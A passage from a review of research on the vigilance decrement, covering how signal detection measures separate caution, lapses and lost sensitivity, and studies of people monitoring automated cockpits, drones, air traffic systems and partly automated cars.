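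The reverse mistake is also possible. If the observer's threshold had stayed the same and d′ had fallen from 3 to 2.5, the hit rate would also have dropped from 69% to 50%. The false alarm rate would have stayed at 0.6%, so there is about a 29% chance that the observer would have raised no false alarms in either block. In that case, the results would match the table. *Beyond detection rate* concludes that tasks with so few false alarms can't distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity.

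More data would help. With 1,000 non-signals in each block, the observer would raise about six false alarms in the first block and one in the second, and the corrected estimate of d′ would average close to 3 in both. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which a log-linear corrected measure called Az performed well when false alarms were scarce. This is compatible with the example, partly because Az runs from 0.5 to 1 and changes little near the top. Measured by Az, the false loss in the table is a drop from only 0.985 to 0.966.

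The A′ measure performed worse in the simulations. It fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity had not changed. When there are no false alarms, its formula reduces to:

A′ = 0.75 + H/4

A′ then depends only on the hit rate, so it has to fall whenever hits do.

There is also evidence of the problem in real data. In 2021, Luna and colleagues compared laboratory and online participants who did the task with displaced arrows, and found a highly significant fall in A′. But the fall appeared only among people whose false alarm rate was close to zero, and not among those who began with a relatively high rate.

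### The animal-word experiment

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with a 12-minute online task. Words appeared for a fifth of a second each, about 46 a minute, and participants pressed a key when a word named a four-legged animal. In the standard version, each block of 100 words contained 10 signals, such as "cougar" and "llama", and 90 ordinary words, such as "apple". In the other version, lures replaced 10 of the ordinary words. The lures were animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster", which could prompt false alarms.

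Hits fell in both versions. When Thomson and colleagues counted false alarms to all the non-signals, participants seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter. But most of the non-signals were words like "apple", which hardly anyone mistakes for an animal. When they compared the signals with only the lures, participants still became stricter but did not lose sensitivity.

Fraulini and colleagues object that this task has three kinds of event, whereas the usual theory assumes two. Participants might use one threshold to separate ordinary words from lures and another to separate lures from signals, so a single pair of measures can't describe what they are doing. This criticism of the statistics is fair, but telling a llama from a lobster is the hardest part of the task, so a loss of sensitivity should be easiest to see there.

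Their reply also argues that the many ordinary words would deplete the resources people need to tell signals from lures. If so, resource theory predicts a decline in this ability, but it did not decline. Fraulini and colleagues make a stronger case that Thomson's group neglected much of the earlier evidence for lost sensitivity, and that nobody controlled where or how the online participants did the task. They accept that observers become stricter, but think it is too early to rule out a loss of sensitivity as well.

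The same five critics then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that hits fell overall, although in the version with lures they partly recovered after the third of the five blocks. The students became stricter, as before, but their sensitivity rose over time, whether measured by d′ or A′. It also rose in the comparison of signals with lures.

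This result is hard for resource theory to explain, but it doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity. The students may have been getting better at remembering which animals counted, which could have hidden a decline. Lures also make the task less like most monitoring jobs. The psychologist Harry Jerison warned in 1977 that deliberately encouraging false alarms may remove what makes a task a good test of sustained attention.

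### Lapses of attention

Observers can also miss signals because they have stopped watching. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but standard signal detection measures do not account for it. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion stops watching for a fifth of events and reports no signals during those lapses. Hits fall from 84% to 67% and false alarms from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35. The observer seems less sensitive and more cautious, even though their sensitivity and criterion have not changed for the events they watched.

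A hit rate and a false alarm rate are only two numbers, so they can't separate sensitivity, caution, lapses and guesses. The psychologists Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani proposed varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it, which produces an S-shaped psychometric curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to read the curve:

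- **Stricter criterion.** The whole curve shifts to the right, because observers need a stronger signal before they report it.
- **Lower sensitivity.** The curve becomes less steep, because observers are worse at telling signals that are just above the threshold from those just below it.
- **Lapses and guesses.** The top of the curve falls short of 100% when observers miss signals that would be obvious to anyone watching. The bottom rises above zero when they guess that a signal is present.

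McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), they report that observers had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses by the last block. The loss of sensitivity is notable because their method should distinguish it from lapses and caution. But even a real loss may have only a small effect on performance, and Gyles and colleagues attribute most of the fall in detection in such studies to the stricter criterion.

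Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same method to Luna and colleagues' data from 553 people who had done the task with displaced arrows. The apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, while the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses remained. This does not directly overturn McCarley and Yamani's 2021 result, which came from different data.

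They suggest that the two tasks differ because McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it may have faded. An inspector who forgets what a good part looks like still gets worse at finding bad ones. But a reference image might solve a memory problem, while it would do little for failing perception.

Later studies offer less support for lost sensitivity:

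- Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, describes two online experiments with 102 and 192 participants. There was decisive evidence of a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity.
- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, found in a preregistered replication that caution and lapses accounted for most of the decline.
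- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants, found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. It also traced an apparent loss in an earlier study to a statistical model that did not fit the data properly.

McCarley and Yamani worked on several of these studies, so the studies are not fully independent. But the later results differ from their 2021 finding, which makes it less likely that they were simply confirming what they already believed.

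### What remains of the decrement and how to reduce it

These corrections change the explanation for missed signals, but not the number that people miss. The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong, and lapses increase in most studies that measure them separately. Sensitivity probably falls in some tasks, particularly fast ones that rely on memory, but researchers have often overestimated how widespread the loss is. Even Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result could partly reflect lapses, because an observer who isn't looking has to guess.

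The stricter criterion is not inevitable either. Gyles and colleagues asked people to act as cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four numbers and judged whether together they indicated an attack. The researchers told them that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above 500. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the criterion stayed stable and sensitivity slightly improved. Hits and false alarms each changed by only about one percentage point.

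The stated figure of 500 may have kept the criterion steady, but the study had no comparison group without it to test this. Signals also made up 20% of events, far more than in most monitoring jobs. Gyles and colleagues contrast this with another number task, in which at most 2% of events were signals and hits fell by about 35 points between the first six minutes and the second six.

Lapses are harder to dismiss as a sensible adjustment. They rose from about 5% to 7% of events in the cybersecurity task, even though detection hardly changed. If some part of the decrement is universal, lapses are a better candidate than lost sensitivity. However, an increase this small matters little in some jobs, and a 12-minute task can't show how much lapses would increase over several hours.

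An employer therefore needs to know which change is causing the misses. Mammogram readers also shift their criteria, so the question matters outside the laboratory. The table matches each change with remedies from the experiments described so far.

| Change | Typical sign | Possible remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Hits and false alarms both fall | State a clear threshold, add artificial signals or penalise misses more heavily | More false alarms |
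| More lapses | Observers miss obvious signals | Provide rests, keep warnings on screen until someone responds or add a second observer | Extra staff, or a machine that can recognise the problem |
| Lower sensitivity | Observers confuse signals with non-signals more often, wherever they set the threshold | Slow the pace, make signals clearer or show a reference image | Slower work or a more expensive display |

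The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If inspectors miss faults because their attention lapses, telling them to report more doubtful items will lead them to raise more false alarms about the items they examine, and they will still miss the faults they never looked at.

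## Simulated cockpits and drone control

In most of the experiments described so far, people watched a display and did little else. Pilots and drone operators usually have other work while they supervise a machine, which might keep them alert or distract them from it. Researchers have studied this in simulators where automation does part of the job and sometimes makes errors.

### Steering, managing fuel and watching the engines

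Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation from NASA that runs on an ordinary computer. It shows three tasks in separate windows. Participants steer by using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window. They manage fuel by switching pumps on and off to keep the two main tanks at a set level, although some pumps occasionally fail. They also watch four gauges that show engine temperature and pressure. The pointers normally waver around the middle of the scale, and a malfunction moves one of them off centre.

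Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America automated the engine monitoring. The participants did the other two tasks while watching for malfunctions the automation missed. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

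### Consistent automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people in total. They suspected that people who see a machine perform the same way for a while make up their minds about it too early and stop checking it. If so, people should miss fewer failures when the machine's reliability keeps changing.

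The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the test of this idea in detail. Twenty-four adults each did four half-hour sessions, with 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

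Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected only about 32% of its failures, although people detected over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. When the automation's reliability varied, detection exceeded 80% after the first 40 minutes. The number of failures can't explain the difference, because both conditions averaged 4.5 failures every ten minutes. The variable group didn't neglect its other work either, since both groups steered and managed fuel equally well.

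According to the 1993 paper, the problem appeared about 20 minutes after the automation took over, which is similar to the usual timing of the vigilance decrement. But the gap between the groups grew at least partly because the variable group improved, so its appearance after 20 minutes doesn't by itself show that anyone's performance fell. Participants also worked in four separate half-hour sessions, so the results across sessions don't show performance over one long watch.

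The instructions may also have contributed to the low detection rate. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the engine monitoring would be automated, though they added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why variable reliability helped. But they make it harder to call the misses complacency, because participants who put steering first were partly doing as they were told.

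An employer would care about how many malfunctions the person and the machine catch together. If the machine catches 87.5% and the person catches 32% of the rest, together they catch 91.5%, much better than the 75% a person catches working alone. But if the machine catches only 56.25% and the person catches the same 32% of the rest, the total is about 70%, and the employer would do better with the automation off.

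In the 1993 paper's other experiment, people had no steering or fuel management to do. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. People could evidently see the malfunctions, and consistent automation alone did not make them stop looking, so the misses depended on having other tasks to do at the same time.

Another experiment in the technical report supports this. When a computer took over steering or fuel management for ten minutes, participants responded faster to engine malfunctions, apparently because they had more attention to spare. They also detected more malfunctions, although this improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and practice reduced the benefit.

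Experienced pilots had a similar problem. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, includes a comparison of 8 pilots with 12 non-pilots. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when working by hand, but only about 55% of those that the automation missed. They did better than the non-pilots overall, so experience did help.

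### Watching for a single failure

People in these experiments soon learned that the automation made mistakes, because it made at least two every ten minutes. Real automation may work for months without a fault. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), which tested what happens when the automation fails only once in a half-hour session.

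One group did all three flight tasks at once, another did only the engine monitoring, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task with no flight simulation. The researchers compared how many people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes with how many noticed one in the last ten.

Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late than when it came early, both among those doing all three flight tasks and among those doing the simple vigilance task. But people who only monitored the engines noticed it equally well early or late. People doing all three tasks were also worse at spotting the automation's failure than engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand.

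This counts against the universal claim, which predicts a decline in all three groups. The people who only watched the engines should have declined, because they spent half an hour watching for an event that happened once, at a time set by a machine. They had the same gauges as the people who did decline, so neither the display nor the rarity of the failure can be enough to cause a decrement.

The pattern is also hard to explain with theories that blame only monotony or only a heavy load. Monotony should have affected the people with three tasks least, and a heavy load should not have affected those with the simple task. Perhaps watching four moving gauges was interesting enough to hold people's attention without overloading them, which would fit the earlier finding, not always reproduced, that performance holds steady under a moderate load.

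The length of the malfunction may be a simpler explanation. In the earlier experiments, a malfunction lasted up to ten seconds. If this one lasted about as long, someone with nothing else to do could look away briefly and still catch it, while someone busy steering might not look back in time. The people watching the engines might then have become less attentive without missing more failures. That might satisfy an employer, but it would be weaker evidence that their attention held up.

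Using a single failure makes the experiment more realistic, but each session then gives only a detection or a miss, so the researchers could not trace a decline within one person's watch. They could only compare the share of people who noticed an early failure with the share who noticed a late one, and the difference between those shares is hard to measure precisely.

Suppose 80% of people would notice an early failure and 70% would notice a late one, a decline of 10 percentage points, which is the average that Teichner found. If 20 people faced each kind of failure, we would expect 16 to notice the early one and 14 the late one. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need nearly 300 people facing each kind. A finding that people did "equally well" in both periods can therefore rule out a very large decline but not an ordinary decrement.

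A single signal also provides too little data to separate sensitivity from caution. Molloy and Parasuraman's result is good evidence that the size of the decline depends on the task, because the groups' performance changed differently over time. It is not strong enough on its own to show that anyone avoided a decline completely.

### Handing the task back

If people notice malfunctions better when they do the monitoring themselves, giving them the task back from time to time may help. This is called adaptive task allocation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested it over three half-hour sessions in the same flight simulation.

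In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines without automation for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had detected too few failures up to that point had to do this. A control group had automation throughout.

All of the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then performed the task manually for ten minutes. Once the automation resumed, both detected significantly more failures than the control group.

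The papers that Morrison collected include an early account of this work, with 18 non-pilots. In the two groups that temporarily took back manual control of the task, average detection rose from about 35% beforehand to about 62% afterwards. The control group detected only about 30% in the first ten minutes after the automation returned. Pilots also improved after a period of manual control.

The benefit was large, but it faded as the automated period went on. Parasuraman's group therefore gave another set of participants two spells of manual control, half an hour apart. Their detection was significantly better after the spells than before. The researchers suggested that repeated spells might prevent the problem indefinitely, but they tested only two.

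It is also unclear why manual control helped. Taking over may have renewed participants' interest in the engines. But they also handled 16 malfunctions in those ten minutes, far more than the automation normally left to them. Seeing so many could have reminded them what a malfunction looked like or led them to expect more, much as artificial targets helped the sonar operators. To find out, researchers could show one group extra malfunctions without giving them control. The answer matters to employers because inserting test malfunctions may be easier than repeatedly switching off a working system.

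Handing tasks back too often can hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, steering switched between the person and the computer 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results suggested that performance got worse as switches increased. The decline was smaller when participants chose the moment to switch than when the computer did.

### Ninety minutes of static and adaptive automation

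*Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité* (Avril, 2020) describes a later experiment that compared the two arrangements over a longer period and tracked where people looked. Eighty students, in eight groups of ten, did the same three flight tasks for 90 minutes, pausing only to fill in questionnaires after 30 and 60 minutes. Depending on the group, the automated engine monitoring caught 0%, 56.25%, 87.5% or 100% of the malfunctions. Half of the students had this automation throughout (static automation). The others monitored the engines by hand from minute 30 to minute 40 and from minute 60 to minute 70 (adaptive automation).

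The table compares the first ten minutes with the last ten. Looking time is how many of the 600 seconds in each period students spent looking at the engine gauges. Detection is the share of the automation's failures that they caught, so there is no figure for perfect automation.

| Malfunctions caught by the automation | Looking time, static | Detection, static | Looking time, adaptive | Detection, adaptive |
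|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 → 101 | 55% → 94% | 66 → 80 | 73% → 94% |
| 56.25% | 71 → 64 | 68% → 73% | 89 → 108 | 78% → 94% |
| 87.5% | 98 → 82 | 65% → 75% | 77 → 73 | 60% → 65% |
| 100% | 77 → 22 | – | 76 → 36 | – |

Detection did not fall in any group. It rose significantly among students whose static automation never worked, and they also responded about a second faster by the end. These students were in effect monitoring the engines manually for an hour and a half while doing two other tasks.

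This is weaker evidence against an inevitable decrement than it first appears. The students practiced for only a few minutes beforehand, so learning during the task could have hidden a decline. Without working automation, they also had to deal with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, too many to test monitoring for rare events. The students whose automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions had a more realistic task, but each saw only two failures every ten minutes. That is 20 failures per group in each ten-minute period, so a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to two failures.

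The students with unreliable automation also did much better than Parasuraman's participants with constant reliability, who caught about 32% of malfunctions. This may be because malfunctions were easier to notice in Avril's version, where a pointer froze at the very top or bottom of its gauge instead of wavering off centre. Avril also asked students to do all three tasks as well as they could, instead of telling them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

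The clearest change over time was in where the students looked. By the end, those with perfect static automation looked at the gauges 71% less, while those whose automation never worked looked at them 68% more. We would expect this of sensible people learning how far they can rely on a machine. The drop is not a vigilance decrement, because the students with perfect automation had no failures to miss.

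A first failure after 90 minutes could still be dangerous, because by then the students were looking at the gauges less than 4% of the time. Spread evenly, that is about a third of a second in every ten seconds, which might be enough to notice a frozen pointer, but if they looked in a few long glances, they would probably miss it. Avril did not test this by making the perfect automation fail.

Trust seems to have influenced some of this behaviour. Under static automation, students whose trust in the machine grew tended to look at the gauges less (a correlation of −0.47). This link did not appear under adaptive automation, perhaps because the spells of manual control kept people checking the gauges regardless of how much they trusted the machine.

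In their journal article, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues conclude that looking time changed much less under adaptive automation. That is true for the automation that never worked, but the difference was modest for perfect automation, where looking time still fell by about half. These students looked at the gauges for 49 seconds in the ten minutes before their first spell of manual control, 112 seconds during it and 58 seconds in the ten minutes after it, so little of the extra attention lasted.

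The effect on detection was inconsistent. Among students whose automation caught 87.5%, detection rose from 50% to 79% in the first manual spell and was still 70% in the ten minutes after it, a pattern much like Parasuraman's. But after the second spell, detection fell to 65%, lower than just before that spell. By the end, detection was higher with adaptive automation than with static automation at one level of reliability (94% against 73%) and lower at the other (65% against 75%). Each group had ten students, too few to read much into either difference.

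### Supervising four drones

Drone operators often do several jobs at once during long, monotonous missions. Wohleber et al. simulated this work by having 131 psychology students control four drones for two hours. The drones flew their routes automatically. The students also answered messages, reported unidentified aircraft and checked warning lights, but the researchers kept the pace slow, at about two tasks a minute.

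The study concentrated on two surveillance tasks. In the easier one, students counted green diamonds among other shapes laid over an image. In the harder one, they checked whether the automation had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. For each image, the automation recommended an answer, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change it. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% for the rest.

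Accuracy in the tank task declined in an unusual pattern, and it declined more with the less reliable automation. With that automation, accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable automation, accuracy had a smaller dip in the second hour. Accuracy at counting diamonds held up better, especially with the more reliable automation, where it was back at or above its starting level for most of the second hour.

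The recovery at the end suggests that the students still had the capacity to do the task. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and they may have made a final effort, like Bergum and Lehr's trainees who knew when their watch would finish. The students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, well below the level that resource theorists usually associate with a decrement. Wohleber et al. suggest that even light work may have slowly depleted the students' resources, and that a loss of motivation may have worsened the decrement. The students did become much less engaged, and after 45 minutes they left more images unexamined.

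However, some of the variation in performance may have come from the images themselves. Students saw only seven to nine images of each kind in each 15-minute period, and the number of images and the automation's reliability varied slightly between periods. In the diamond task, accuracy dropped in the second period, recovered in the third and dropped again in the fourth, whichever automation the students had. Fatigue is unlikely to cause this pattern, but harder images in the second and fourth periods could.

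The same problem could affect the tank task, where accuracy dropped sharply in both groups between 75 and 90 minutes. That problem is less likely to explain the next 15 minutes, when accuracy fell further with the less reliable automation but partly recovered with the more reliable one. So the evidence that reliability affected the decline is stronger than the evidence about when it began.

### Why reliability had different effects

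In the flight simulation, it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 56.25% or 87.5% of malfunctions, as long as the rate stayed constant. In the drone study, less reliable automation made the decline worse. Differences in what people had to do may help explain these results.

Parasuraman's automation fixed the malfunctions it caught, so participants had to notice only the ones it missed and were scored only on those. The drone operators had to approve or correct every recommendation, so less reliable automation gave them more mistakes to find and correct, and they reported a higher workload. If sustained work causes the decline, we would expect it to be steeper for them.

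In the drone study's tank task, students agreed with the automation less and less as time went on, especially when it was unreliable. They did not start confirming every recommendation, which might have explained the result. A student who did that would be right 86.7% of the time with the better automation but only 60% of the time with the worse one, so the same loss of effort would look much more serious with bad advice.

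Wohleber et al. had expected the opposite, because a tired person can save effort by accepting a machine's advice. They suggest that the students increasingly ignored the advice because checking it may have felt like an extra task. By the end, students were relying on the automation less than its accuracy justified, even when it was right 86.7% of the time, so growing complacency was not the danger in this study. A designer who made the advice less prominent, assuming that tired operators always trust machines too much, could make the operators' performance worse.

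The flight experiment may also have missed a real effect of reliability. Only six people had automation that was consistently 87.5% reliable, and each faced two failures every ten minutes, so the researchers had only 12 failures per ten-minute period by which to judge the group.

The 1993 finding that would be most useful to designers is that people monitor better when a machine's reliability changes, but neither Wohleber et al. nor Avril tested it. Reliability often varies with conditions, so a display that told operators when it was likely to be lower might provide some of the same benefit without deliberately making the system worse. This would need its own test, since Parasuraman's participants discovered the changes for themselves.

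### Engagement in drone control and air traffic control

Two drone experiments described by Wohleber et al. suggest that operators may also watch better if they take a more active part in the work. In the first, by Gunn and colleagues, people watched for threat warnings during a simulated target search lasting just over half an hour, and their detection declined. In a follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, people could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and the decrement disappeared.

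People still had to watch for threats before they could act on them, so this result is better evidence against the universal claim than the result with perfectly reliable warnings, which let observers rest. It also supports Hancock's view that people stop watching when they have no control over what they watch. But shooting at a threat gives immediate feedback and may be fun, and either could explain the improvement instead of a greater sense of control. Many monitoring jobs also offer no similar way to act. An operator who spots a fault in a power station, for example, may only be able to report it.

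Air traffic controllers may face a similar change. They now direct aircraft, but new technology could leave them supervising systems that keep aircraft apart automatically. Researchers funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration tested whether greater engagement would prevent a decrement in that role. They trained 16 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology for six weeks on a fairly realistic air traffic simulator. The students then spent four weeks monitoring busy flight corridors for failures of the technology that prevents collisions. The researchers varied how engaged the students were and how narrowly they had to focus their attention.

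The students showed a significant decrement unless they were both in the engaged condition and already had extended practice. The combination might work because practice makes an active role easier to manage, leaving more attention for the failures. If so, experiments on beginners could underestimate how much a better design would help professional controllers, who have years of practice.

The exception should be replicated before anyone relies on it. With 16 people, a modest decline could easily fall short of statistical significance, and the decline vanished in only one combination of conditions. But the experiment has an advantage over most others in this field because it followed the same people for weeks. A researcher testing the engaged version for a single afternoon would have found a decrement and might have concluded that engagement doesn't work.

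## Monitoring a partly automated car

The air traffic students trained for six weeks before they supervised an automatic system. Drivers do a similar job whenever they switch on the automation in a partly automated car. The car steers, controls its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver watches the road for anything the car might mishandle and takes over if necessary. This is Level 2 automation in the standard classification by SAE International, an engineering body.

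The automation may fail without warning, so drivers have to notice the problem themselves. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the road* that such systems can fail to respond to pedestrians, crossing traffic or stopped vehicles. These failures are rare and come at unpredictable times, so a long drive on a quiet road is much like the clock test.

### Hazards in the fog

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Texas Tech University tested whether drivers get worse at this job over time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), they describe a 40-minute simulated drive in which the car drove itself past other cars stopped at intersections. A few stuck out dangerously into its lane, and the automation could not detect them. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

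According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the 22 drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and afterwards described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

The same researchers then changed how demanding the monitoring was. In their 2019 experiment, 60 licensed drivers, in four groups of 15, travelled at a simulated 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog. Two groups passed a stopped car every two seconds and the other two passed one every four seconds. At each pace, the cars alternated between the left and right sides for one group and appeared on a random side for the other. About one car in 19 was dangerous, or 16 hazards every ten minutes at the faster pace and 8 at the slower one.

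Drivers detected more hazards when cars came less often and when the drivers knew which side to watch. Detection fell over time in all four groups, by about 6% in the easiest condition and 20% in the hardest. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second.

Complacency is an unlikely explanation for the decline. The drivers knew that the automation could not detect badly stopped cars, so they had no reason to rely on it for that.

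The results also weigh against the argument by Szalma, Hancock and colleagues that artificial displays often cause the decrement. In 2014, they found that detection stayed steady when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. Greenlee's drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene, but their detection declined.

But the scene was only partly realistic. It had an intersection every 176 feet, which few real roads do. Each stopped car appeared about 175 feet ahead and vanished a third of a second later, whereas a real car at that distance would stay in view until the driver reached it two seconds later. Since people miss far fewer signals when the signals last longer, a driver on a real road might catch many of the hazards that these drivers missed.

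### Overload or boredom

Greenlee and his colleagues attribute the decline to overload. They reasoned that if boredom were the cause, drivers should have performed worse on a less demanding drive, but they performed better. The drivers also lost sensitivity, became more distressed and gave high ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration.

None of this is strong evidence that overload caused the decline. The extra demands reduced detection throughout the drive, but they did not make it fall significantly faster. Even a fresh driver would miss more cars when they appeared briefly and on an unpredictable side, because the driver would sometimes be looking the wrong way. However, detection fell most steeply in the hardest condition, as resource theory predicts, and the groups may have been too small to confirm the difference. In the easiest condition, 15 drivers each faced 8 hazards in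 ten minutes, so a 6% fall amounts to six or seven extra misses.

The loss of sensitivity is doubtful because the researchers measured it with A′, which can fall when people only become more cautious. Suppose a driver's sensitivity (d′) stays at 2.5 while the criterion rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Hits fall from 83% to 71% and false alarms from 6% to 3%, so A′ drops from 0.94 to 0.92, although the driver can tell dangerous cars from safe ones as well as before.

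Something like this may have happened in the experiment, because false alarms fell along with hits. The drivers had practised on a road where 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, almost twice the rate in the main drive, so they probably began by expecting too many hazards. The researchers accept that the practice drive could explain the growing caution but not the loss of sensitivity. Because they measured sensitivity with A′, however, the practice drive could explain at least some of both.

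The workload ratings don't settle the matter either. If overload caused the misses, we would expect drivers in the harder conditions to report a heavier load, but the ratings were about the same in all four groups. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Engagement fell significantly only in the two groups with the faster pace, which counts against boredom as the cause. But when the researchers compared the groups directly, the difference was not significant.

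### Comparing automated and manual driving

A comparison with manual driving is a better test, because manual drivers have to steer as well as watch. If overload causes the decline, manual drivers should get worse at least as quickly as drivers who only watch.

Greenlee's group made this comparison in 2022, again with a 40-minute simulated drive. According to Scanlon and colleagues, detections fell in both conditions. Drivers using automation also raised more false alarms over time and became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones, while manual drivers changed little on either measure. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, report instead that the manual drivers' performance did not change at all.

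The two accounts agree that the decline was worse with automation. Overload can't easily explain this, since the manual drivers had more to do. A resource theorist could reply that experienced drivers steer almost without thinking, or that steering uses different resources from watching. Either reply may be right, but both require a definition of "overload" other than simply having too much to do.

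The comparison is also the best evidence from these experiments that drivers can lose sensitivity. Growing caution reduces false alarms, so it can't explain why drivers with automation raised more of them. But false alarms held steady in the 2018 experiment, fell in the 2019 one and rose in the 2022 one. Because the tasks were so similar, this inconsistency makes it risky to explain the decline from any single experiment.

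Evidence of sleepiness also points towards boredom. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* covers three simulator studies with 59 people, who spent about 48 minutes driving a car themselves and about 48 minutes supervising a self-driving one. Supervising brought out sleepiness that was less apparent when they drove. They took a five-minute alertness test after each drive, which doesn't measure how well they noticed hazards during it.

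Scanlon and colleagues studied 28 people during an hour of manual driving and an hour of automated driving. Brain activity associated with fatigue and the proportion of time that people's eyes were closed increased during both drives, and both were higher with automation. The drivers were evidently getting tired, but these measures don't prove that they had begun to miss things.

### Asking drivers questions

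An extra task should help drivers monitor the car if they are bored, but make them worse at it if they are overloaded. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested these predictions with 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and about 5% of these cars crossed the centre line. Viewers had five seconds to press a key when one did.

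One group only watched. Another heard eight easy general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look for the answer. No question coincided with a hazard.

Average detection across all three groups fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last. The general-knowledge questions reduced the decline. The group given these questions detected 98% of hazards over the whole drive, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. But responses slowed by a similar amount in every group.

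Neither kind of theory predicted this pattern. Boredom theories implied that both kinds of question would help, and overload theories implied that both would hurt. Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions made drivers more alert but also competed with the visual task, so the two effects cancelled out. This is plausible, but they proposed it to fit the result, and testing it would require a new experiment.

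They also conclude from the fall in sensitivity and the rise in caution that drivers both ran out of resources and disengaged. Their measure of sensitivity was again A′. Lapses alone could explain most of the fall in hits. If drivers stopped watching for an extra 5% of the cars, a hit rate of 98.7% would drop to 93.8%, the observed figure. A spoken question every five or six minutes might work by interrupting those lapses.

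The decline was much smaller than in Greenlee's first experiment. The longer time to respond may be one reason, although the two simulations differed in many other ways.

### Steering and watching together

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments, with 123 participants in total, in which people steered while watching for targets. Participants turned a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving marker for about 12 minutes. Meanwhile, letters appeared on another screen, and participants pressed a pedal for every letter except X. The blank gap between letters was one, two or four seconds in the first experiment, and one or four seconds in the second.

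Some aspects of performance declined faster than others. In the first experiment, people kept responding correctly to about 98% of the target letters, but their responses slowed whatever the gap between letters. With one-second and four-second gaps, they got better and then worse at holding back when an X appeared. With two-second gaps, this ability stayed steady.

In the second experiment, participants practised steering first, and their steering then got steadily worse. Their responses slowed with four-second gaps but not with one-second gaps. With one-second gaps, hits rose slightly and then fell. With four-second gaps, the paper reports no change in hits in its results but a steady decline in its discussion.

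Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and opportunity cost all contribute to the decrement. They had decided in advance that a decline at the fast pace would suggest overload and one at the slow pace would suggest underload, so almost any decline would have supported one theory or the other. Their results are more useful as a warning about measurement, because in the first experiment response times showed a decrement at every pace but hits showed none.

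The experiments don't show what happens on long drives. In Greenlee's 2019 experiment, the main drop came between the first and second ten minutes, and Rann and Almor's session was nearly over by then. Their targets also made up 80% of the letters, whereas a driver may travel for hours without an automation failure. Their participants steered throughout, so they were not supervising automation.

### Evidence from the road

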